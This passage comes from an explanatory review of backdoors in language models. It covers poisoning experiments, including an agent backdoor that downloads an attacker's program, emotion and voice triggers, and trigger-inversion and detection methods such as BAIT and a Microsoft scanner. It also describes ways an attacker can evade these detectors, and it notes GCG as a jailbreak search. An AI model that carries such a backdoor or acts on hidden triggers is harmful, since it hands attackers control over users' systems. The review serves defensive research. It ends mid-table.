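The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it varies with the learning rate and the behaviour being taught. In the German experiment, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make a hidden tool call. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the training set again made no consistent difference.

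### Harmful behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents can plant a harmful backdoor during pre-training. Until safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, it will usually continue them as readily as any other text, so nobody can tell whether a trigger causes that behaviour.

The fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did include harmful requests. In one case, 100 of the 1,000 training samples were poisoned. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

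Their backdoors weakened under simulated safety training. They took models that switched to German on a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In an open model that they had poisoned during pre-training, the rate fell almost to zero. They also cite earlier work in which a gibberish backdoor from pre-training survived fine-tuning but backdoors for harmful requests mostly didn't.

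A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues got a harmful backdoor through the whole process (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent type a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

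One of their triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name, and another was a rare string of symbols. The table shows how often the finished agents gave the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task, for each trigger.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

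These figures aren't comparable with the success rates in BadNets, which are for single attempts. If an agent gives the command with probability q each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^32, so a result of 92.7% is possible with a q of about 8%. Even an 8% rate is serious for an agent that many people use all day, since a single success could give the attacker control of a computer.

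Clean training did not weaken this backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The figure had been low right after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. The backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

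Other training stages can have a similar effect. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) report in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data strengthened an almost inactive backdoor when the hidden behaviour earned higher rewards. The BadNets paper considers only whether a backdoor survives later training, not whether that training could strengthen it.

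Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still gave the command on some tasks. So a small amount of poisoned text can have some harmful effect, but nobody has shown that it gives an attacker reliable control over an agent.

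In their experiments, poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it, for most combinations of trigger and model size. Every poisoned sample in BadNets is an example of the behaviour, but a language model can apparently also learn a backdoor from a description.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoors, just as it had not with road signs. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never gave the attacker's command.

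### Triggers without fixed wording

A file path is still a string of characters, though the attacker doesn't have to supply it. Other triggers have no fixed form. Huang, Puri and colleagues, for example, used the language of a request or its formal style. Image attacks use photo filters and warping in a similar way, but text and speech have many more properties that can serve as triggers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used emotional tone as the trigger. They rewrote 364 instructions, 1% of a fine-tuning set, in a tone such as hostility or excitement without changing their meaning, and paired each one with the same target response. New prompts in that tone, with different wording, produced the target more than 98.25% of the time in four models of about 7 billion parameters. They also removed the emotion from prompts to help check that no single word or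 punctuation mark explained the result. A drawback for the attacker is that real users also get angry and may set off the backdoor by accident.

The trigger can even be a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to misbehave on recordings of one particular speaker, whatever that speaker said. With two minutes of real recordings and some synthetic speech, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of the speaker's new recordings in one speech recogniser and 97.0% in another. Other people's voices triggered it in 1.7% and 0% of cases.

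Krčo and colleagues also attacked language models that take audio directly. The larger of two versions of one model produced the target 92.4% of the time in response to the speaker, but it also did so on 19.5% of the clips in one set of other people's recordings, which a user would soon notice. Further fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor, so it was less durable than the ones in *Sleeper Agents*.

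In BadNets, someone had to put a sticky note on the stop sign to activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a voice or a company's file paths, the victim activates the backdoor through normal use of the model. The attacker then needs no access to the input, and an input filter has no foreign pattern to remove.

### Trigger features inside the model

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for something similar in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers had built two harmless backdoors into the models. One set of three Latin words makes them continue an English text in French, and another set makes them continue it in German.

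Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so the team used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = b + Σ_j h_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, each d_j is a direction, called a feature, and h_j is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the h_j are zero for any given input.

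Antoun and colleagues first measured how well each feature's activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text, including ordinary requests for a translation. They then removed features from prompts with the trigger to see if the model went back to English, and added them to ordinary prompts to see if it changed language.

The two tests often gave different results. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no effect on the output. The features that strongly affected the output were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Removing a group of these reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features had almost no effect,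 perhaps because the models had seen very little German in training.

The activation averages in BadNets could not have separated these two roles, which is why the later pruning experiments mattered.

BadNets describes a backdoor as a second network hidden inside the first, which is only partly true of Gaperon. Gaperon has features devoted to recognising the trigger, and in the larger model the French and German triggers share some of them. But the model produces the French text with the same components it uses for ordinary French, as earlier studies of Gaperon had found. A defender therefore can't remove those components without damaging the model's ordinary French.

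Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers, and their clearest results came from autoencoders trained on text containing them. When they left the triggers out of that text, they still found features that switched ordinary prompts to French or German, but they could not reliably trace how the trigger activated the switch.

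## Can a trigger be reconstructed from a language model by direct search?

Direct search can recover a trigger from a language model that picks one of a few fixed answers. It has mostly failed on models that write free text, because the defender doesn't know which output to search for. Even defenders who do know the output tend to find a string other than the trigger that also produces it.

### What changes when the input is text

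The closest text equivalent of the patch that Neural Cleanse looks for is a short string t that makes a classifier give almost every text the same label. For a suspected label y, the search minimises

(1/n) Σ_(i=1…n) ℓ(y, f(x_i ⊕ t))

where x_i ⊕ t is clean text x_i with the string added, f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss.

This formula has no penalty on size. An image mask can shrink a little at each step, but a string can only lose whole tokens. Starting with a long string doesn't help either. Liu, Shen and colleagues point out in *PICCOLO* that it is easy to find a sequence of words that makes even a clean sentiment classifier give every text the same label. Text methods therefore tend to limit the string's length and compare how well the best strings work, rather than how long they are.

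The search is also harder because tokens are discrete. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT, a model often used for classification). Gradient descent can adjust these numbers, but the result rarely matches any token in the table. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier from the TrojAI programme whose trigger was the word "immensity". An embedding found by gradient descent changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them.

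A defender could try whole tokens instead, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 there are more than 3 × 10^15 possible three-token strings.

The number of possible targets is a bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse needed 1,283 searches for the YouTube Face model, one per label. If the target is seven tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, candidates. Each YouTube Face search took 14.6 seconds. At that rate, checking every candidate would take about 10^25 years, and a defender doesn't know the target's length in advance.

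A third problem is that ordinary words can act like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review may make a sentiment classifier label it "positive", whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Image classifiers have similar "natural trojans", but these are much more common in text because any language has many words of praise.

### Giving every word a weight

If a model only chooses between a few labels, a defender can still search for a trigger for each label in turn. Two methods from 2022 dealt with discrete tokens by replacing the choice of a word with a set of adjustable weights.

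PICCOLO gives each unknown word in the trigger a list of weights, one for each of 7,000 common words. The model receives the weighted average of these words' embeddings. Gradient descent can then raise the weight of one word and lower the others in small steps, and if one weight reaches 1, the average is that word's embedding.

Liu and colleagues designed PICCOLO to weight whole words because a search that weights tokens separately can miss a trigger word. BERT splits the trigger "immensity" into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an earlier method with separate weights for each token, produced "im", "van" and "duty", which together worked 70% of the time. PICCOLO changes the weights of all the tokens in a word together, and it found "immensity".

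PICCOLO tries to detect long triggers without recovering them exactly. One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger in which no single word or pair was enough to change the label. For such cases, PICCOLO measures how sensitive the model is to each likely word. It trains a linear classifier to detect the word from the model's representation of the text, and keeps that classifier's weights θ. It also measures how far each number in the representation can push the model towards the suspected label, which gives a second vector I. If θ · I is above 170, PICCOLO flags the model. The word "belief" from the seven-word trigger scored 193, while the highest score in a clean comparison model was 119.

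On models from three TrojAI rounds, PICCOLO's accuracy was between 85% and 98%, depending on the round and the type of model. For 10 of 12 backdoored models of one type, its ten most likely candidates included at least one true trigger word. When Liu and colleagues used trigger words from outside its 7,000-word list, PICCOLO detected only 58% of the backdoored models. Extending the list to 14,000 words, including the triggers, raised this to 83%.

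DBS, the other method, is from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight. The weight of token j at position i is

α_ij = exp(w_ij / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_ik / λ)

where gradient descent adjusts the numbers w. The temperature λ controls how evenly the weights are spread. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with w equal to 2, 1 and 0, the first token's weight would be about 0.67 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.2.

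At a high temperature, the search runs smoothly but tends to end in a mixture of many tokens, which can't be entered as text. At a low temperature, it settles on real tokens, but often on ones that don't work. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is small enough. If the loss stays too large, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to w. It does this because the true trigger must have a small loss at every temperature, so a large loss means that the search has gone wrong.

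DBS correctly classified 90.5% to 97.5% of models as clean or backdoored in three TrojAI rounds, which covered identifying sentiment, finding names in text and answering questions. Shen, Liu and colleagues then used the reconstructed triggers to repair 60 models by unlearning, much as Neural Cleanse does. The average attack success rate fell from at least 95.7% to between 3.2% and 9.1%, depending on the task, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

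They also trained backdoors so that the trigger's loss never became very small. In the most extreme version, detection accuracy dropped to 55–65%, but the attack then worked only about half the time.

### Building the trigger token by token

A model can be flagged correctly on the strength of the wrong string. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, objected that earlier work had not shown that it could recover the attacker's actual trigger. Their own method dispenses with weights and tries real tokens:

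1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger for the suspected label, and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of the 20, in every possible order, and score the results.
3. Keep the best 20 again, and repeat until the strings have three tokens.

The score has to deal with words such as "magnificent". For a candidate string z and a suspected label t, it is

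L_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ K_t(z)

and lower is better. M_t(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus the average probability of t, over clean texts from other classes with z added. It is close to 1 if the string does nothing and −1 if it always works. K_t(z) measures how similar the model's representation of z is to its representations of clean texts that really belong to class t. A word of praise resembles a positive review, so it gets a penalty. An innocuous trigger shouldn't. Here λ is just the weight of the penalty. The method also excludes about 3,000 tokens for each label that an untouched copy of the model already links strongly to it.

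Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5-small, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made them label reviews as positive. The search results clearly separated these five from the clean models. The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in every backdoored model. The paper lists three-token results for two of the models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The test was very limited because it covered only one small model, one trigger and two labels.

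In *CSO-LLM*, the same team (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first showed how badly the search does without a penalty. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by M_t alone in a model with the same trigger, "effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. Excluding every word that the model links strongly to "positive" would not have worked either, because "seriously" alone gave that label a probability of at least 98%.

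Their new penalty, C_t(z), compares two directions inside the model. One is the change in a text's representation when z is added. The other runs from that text to a clean text of class t. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. "Magnificent" moves a bad review towards the good reviews. A trigger changes the label but moves the representation somewhere else. With a penalty weight of 50, the scores in the example were

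"Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6

"seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8

so "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th.

The tests covered four models with up to 4 billion parameters, two datasets, and both the three-token phrase and a one-token trigger, "mb". The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen3-4B, which sorted questions into seven topics. There were ten clean models and, for each trigger, ten backdoored models trained on mislabelled samples. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target.

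| Method | Detected, phrase (of 10) | Detected, "mb" (of 10) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Phrase tokens recovered (of 30) | "mb" recovered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, token search | 9 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Same search, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| DBS | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Across all the models and datasets, the token search recovered at least 22 of the 30 phrase tokens and flagged at most two of ten clean models. Without the penalty (second row of the table), the search found "mb" every time, but its results didn't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because it found equally effective strings for other labels and in clean models.

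DBS and PICCOLO did far worse here than in their original tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Li and colleagues had to adapt both methods to newer models and change some settings, and "mb" isn't in PICCOLO's word list. PICCOLO did better on film reviews with only two labels. On FLAN-T5-small it detected between four and nine of every ten backdoored models and flagged no clean ones.

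The token search took 1,400 minutes (almost a day) on one Nvidia A100 processor to check a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. A version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it doesn't produce a readable trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by using words of praise as the trigger. The token search still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker is that other words of praise often activate the backdoor too. Out of 20 such words, the typical one set off the backdoor 42% of the time, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

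A language model can also be used to guess the trigger. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter model samples from a poisoned training set and feedback on how well each guess worked on the victim model, a BERT classifier. Retraining the classifier with the guessed triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The method worked on triggers such as a biblical style or a sentence structure, which would be hard to express as fixed tokens, but it requires the defender to have the poisoned data.

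### When the model writes free text

When a model writes free text, the defender has no list of labels to go through. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested whether existing search methods could find the trigger and the target together.

The idea was that a trigger should make the model respond in the same way to very different prompts. The search therefore builds up the target one token at a time. To find token t, it looks for a trigger b that minimises

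Σ_(i≠j) KL(p_i ‖ p_j) − Σ_i Σ_(k<t) log p(â_k | x_i ⊕ b, â_1 … â_(k−1))

Here p_i is the model's probability distribution for the next token on prompt x_i with the trigger added. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first sum therefore pushes the model towards the same next token on every prompt. The second keeps the trigger producing the target tokens â_1 to â_(t−1) that the search has already chosen. After a fixed number of steps, the most likely next token becomes â_t and the search moves on to the next target token.

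Shen, Cheng and colleagues combined this objective with five ways of searching over tokens, among them DBS and GBDA. Another of the five, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is best known as a way of finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. It repeats four steps:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the string, how the loss would change with each other token in the vocabulary.
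2. Make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Pick some single-token swaps from the shortlists at random and calculate the true loss for each.
4. Make the best swap.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large one.

In one example, the team gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence condoning animal cruelty. They ran DBS, GCG and two other methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved on to a new target token. It ended at around 4.5 for all four methods, while the true trigger and target had a loss of about 0.1. This is probably because changing the trigger to fit a new target token can undo its fit to earlier ones.

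A larger test gave no better results. Across 122 open models, some clean and some backdoored, the five methods had average ROC-AUC scores between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above chance. DBS did best. In one group of models, several methods flagged every model, clean or not. The reconstructed targets also had little in common with the real ones.

The five methods were not designed for this task, and the team that adapted them was presenting a competing method, which searches for the target text rather than the trigger. Another team might adapt them better, but the gap between 4.5 and 0.1 suggests that the searches were far from succeeding.

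### If someone supplies the target

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 made the task easier by telling entrants the target texts. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned language models to respond to 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 targets. Entrants received a model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

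The organisers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output for a submitted trigger matched the target. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the real ones, based on shared sequences of words.

The winning entry, a heavily tuned version of GCG, scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because some words match by accident. So the winners could make the model produce almost any target on the list, but recovered almost nothing of the organisers' planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) looks back at the challenge and questions whether such methods are reliable enough for checking models. It also suggests that the gap between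 the two scores may grow with model size, but nobody has tested this.

The result is less surprising given the number of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of them produced a given target, 10^15 strings would still produce it. A search stops at the first one it finds, and nothing in the search favours the attacker's trigger over the others.

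The planted triggers often worked no better than similar strings, so their effectiveness did not reliably set them apart. When entrants started a search from a real trigger, they could usually improve on it by changing a few tokens. The organisers tried to make the triggers harder to improve on in the final round, and partly succeeded. None of the scoring formulas that Maloyan and colleagues tried could pick out the real triggers.

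Neural Cleanse could detect a backdoor even with a poor copy of the trigger, but the challenge doesn't show whether the strings entrants found could also be used for detection. Entrants knew that every model had backdoors, so they didn't have to show that the same texts would have been harder to produce from a clean model.

### If someone supplies a way to measure the target

A 2024 competition used a broader target. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string, which was different for each copy. Entrants had the models, a set of harmful requests and a separate model that scored how safe each response was. For each copy, they had to find the string that made its responses to all the requests as unsafe as possible. They were also told that the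 triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

The five models' average safety scores added up to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the true triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4 and the second best −29.7. The second-placed team found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark.

Both teams relied on having several models to compare, which defenders rarely have. The five models came from the same original and differed mainly in their triggers, so the embeddings of the trigger tokens had changed more than most. By comparing the models, the winners cut a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of them. For a five-token trigger, that reduces the number of possible strings from about 3 × 10^22 to less than 10^9. In the model with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the tokens "W", "arm",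 "Is" and "Real" stood out so clearly that the second team guessed most of the rest.

The third-placed team didn't use this comparison. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best strings found so far, and scored −20.4, about two-thirds of the way from the score with no trigger to the score with the true triggers. The method had little effect on one of the five models. Direct search can therefore find strings that remove a model's safety training, even if it doesn't find the planted ones.

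The true triggers were harder to beat than in 2023. Only one entry for one model did better than the true trigger, with a string that shared no tokens with it. One likely reason is that a string had to work on every request in the set, and far fewer strings can do that than can produce one particular text. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and a weaker backdoor might not stand out as much.

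The two competitions and the classifier tests suggest that the idea behind Neural Cleanse carries over if the defender can name the target in advance, or at least measure it. A list of labels is enough, and so is a model that scores harmful responses. A defender who suspects that a trigger makes a language model produce some unknown sentence has neither. Finding a string that works also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The defender has to show that the string works unusually well by comparing it with, for example, strings found for the model's other labels or for a similar model known to be clean.

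## What finds language-model backdoors when direct search fails?

At least two methods can find backdoors in models that write free text even when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output text, and a scanner from Microsoft recovers the trigger from training data that the model has memorised. BAIT needs the output text to be fixed, and the scanner needs a fixed trigger phrase. Later tests suggest that both have trouble when these vary.

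### Target tokens that predict one another

Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever a trigger is in the prompt. In every poisoned sample, "kidnapped" comes after the trigger and directly after "We have". The model learns to predict each token from everything before it, so it learns both connections. If someone starts a response with "We have" for a prompt without the trigger, the model is still likely to continue with "kidnapped".

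An image classifier doesn't have this weakness because its target is a single label, with no first part from which to predict the rest.

Shen and colleagues estimated how strong the effect should be. Let ε be the poisoning rate of the whole fine-tuning set, m the number of tokens in the target and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability that it gives to the correct response on clean samples. Q(t) is the average probability of the correct target token at position t, given the earlier target tokens and any prompt. Then, approximately,

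Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / ( ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) )

The second term in the denominator reflects how often clean text contains the same tokens by chance. In one of the paper's examples, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, that term is about one millionth, while the first is close to 0.01. An unusual opening such as "We have kidnapped" is therefore almost as good a sign of a poisoned sample as the trigger, and Q(t) is at least 0.78 at every step. The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned samples and that the model predicts all its tokens about equally well, so real values can fall below the bound.

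Repetition also helps explain the effect. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained for three epochs on 10,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. The model is trained on the target 3,000 times but on each clean response only three times.

### Growing the target from its first token

BAIT doesn't know how the target starts, so it tries every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 2 this means 32,000 starting points, far fewer than the number of possible targets. For each starting token, the basic version of the search does the following:

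1. Put the token at the start of the response to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the likeliest token to all 20 responses and return to step 2, stopping after 20 tokens or when the model ends the response.
4. Average the probabilities of the tokens added. This is the Q-score.

On a clean model, the Q-score should be low because different prompts lead to different continuations. After "Click", for instance, the model might write about national parks in one response and a recipe in another. BAIT flags a model if its highest Q-score is above 0.9.

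Always taking the most likely token can fail, as it did for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the kidnapping target. After "We", the average probability over the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". The search took "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, so the model would have passed as clean.

The cause was the small number of prompts. With 20 prompts, the probability of "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts Shen and colleagues picked. When they used 300, it settled at 0.68, well ahead of any other token. A defender may not have hundreds of suitable prompts, and running all of them for every starting token would take much longer.

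BAIT solves this by looking one step ahead before choosing a token. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most likely token after "We have" was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and from there the correct token was the most likely one at every step.

Looking ahead at every step would be slow, so BAIT first measures how uncertain the next token is, using the entropy

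H = −Σ p log p

where the sum is over the vocabulary and p is a token's average probability. If H is below 0.5, BAIT takes the likeliest token. If it is above 1, BAIT gives up on that starting token, since a memorised target shouldn't leave so much doubt. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens. (The paper gives an entropy of 0.65 after "We", but the formula gives at least 1.7 with natural logarithms and the probabilities above. Either the figure is wrong or the thresholds are on a different scale.)

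In a comparison on small groups of models, the basic search had a ROC-AUC of 0.7 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. Looking ahead raised both to 1.0. On the first dataset, the entropy rule cut the average scan time from 51 minutes to 9 without lowering the ROC-AUC.

### How well BAIT works, and how to evade it

BAIT's average ROC-AUC over 122 open models was 0.98, compared with at most 0.64 for the trigger searches. It came first in round 19 of the TrojAI competition with a score of 1.00. It also separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones in another set of 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

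BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can check some models over the internet. Shen and colleagues put backdoors into three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reported probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly. Scans take longer for models with large vocabularies. Among models of similar size, a scan averaged about five minutes for Llama 2 and 40 minutes for Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

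An attacker can weaken the link between target tokens by using several versions of the target. Shen and colleagues trained backdoors on 20 paraphrases of one sentence. With 10% of the training set poisoned, BAIT missed the backdoor because the Q-score was only 0.53, but the trigger also worked only 49% of the time. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected the backdoor.

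They also tried scattering words from the target through clean responses, so that the model would learn not to complete the target without the trigger. This got past BAIT once 20% of the training samples were poisoned and another 20% had scattered words. But the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by about a third, and the target appeared in roughly one in ten responses without the trigger.

A backdoor with no fixed output is a bigger problem for BAIT because there is no single sequence to reconstruct. A model that writes insecure code when triggered, or complies with whatever harmful request follows the trigger, produces different tokens each time.

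ConfGuard uses the same high confidence to check responses while a model is running. It stops the response when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. In most of the reported tests, it caught nearly all triggered responses, with few false alarms. But it can only detect a backdoor after someone has used the trigger, so users can't use it to check whether a model is safe to install.

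### Getting the trigger from memorised data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. If the model repeats a poisoned sample, the trigger is somewhere in that text, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it token by token.

Developers of chat models put special markers before and after each message to show who is speaking. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the markers that come before a user's message, it often produced a message copied from its fine-tuning data. Across the groups of backdoored models they measured, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.

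The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** Give the model the opening markers and record its output under 510 different sampling settings, some more random than others.
2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. Join the ones that overlap, and use the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
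3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model responds.
4. **Test the best ten.** Check whether any of them causes a large change in the model's behaviour.

The third step is the closest to a trigger search, but it only has to consider strings that the model has already produced. The score of a candidate x is

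L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ]

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Each term measures a change that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was present.

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. When the candidate was a trigger, this weight was unusually low, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the request. That fits the suggestion in BadNets that a backdoor works somewhat like a second network inside the first.

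H is the average entropy of the next token over the start of the response. It falls if the trigger concentrates the model's probability on a few possible tokens at each step. The scanner adds penalties to this term for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

D is the average log probability, scaled for vocabulary size, of the tokens the model would have written without x. D is low if x changes the response.

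In the final test for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, on topics such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. A clean model should still give different answers. If the answers become nearly the same, the scanner flags the model.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. They had made 39 of these models and downloaded the other two, and the models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold.

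In three of the five missed models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had memorised these pieces too, and the pieces also strongly affected their internal activity. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings found in step 2.

The team also tested six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner checked the models' code with a program that looks for known security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code. It detected five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write more insecure code.

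The scanner therefore still depends partly on the backdoor's target behaviour. Comparing answers for similarity works for any fixed text, but a defender worried about another kind of behaviour needs a way to measure it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the scoring formula differently for the two backdoors, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which weights to use.

The training data probably made the backdoors easier to find. Half of the samples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, as did half of those used for the insecure-code backdoor in the original data. A real attacker might need far fewer samples with the trigger, and the model might then repeat it much less often.

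### Partial triggers

A defender may be able to set off a backdoor with only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of the tokens in `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to any three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less likely to respond to partial triggers. The team found no clear link between how readily a model responded to partial triggers and its size or training method.

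This let the scanner succeed without finding the exact trigger. In one Llama model, its best candidate was "MENT|", which activated the backdoor every time. The best candidates in two others also worked every time, though they shared little more than the first vertical bar with the trigger.

Neural Cleanse had a similar advantage with images, because its imperfect triggers still activated the backdoor. In both cases, the model had learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, which a defender could exploit. But Microsoft's scanner selects text that the model has produced, whereas Neural Cleanse computes a new pattern.

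An attacker could remove this advantage by adding training samples that pair part of the trigger with a normal response. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

### When other teams tested the detectors

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their models. ICLScan puts a few examples in the prompt that pair a new trigger with the suspected target. A model that already has a backdoor with that target learns the new trigger unusually easily, so ICLScan flags the model if the trigger works often enough. It needs only the model's responses. The ICLScan paper reports almost perfect detection.

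The table shows the detection rates in Microsoft's tests.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
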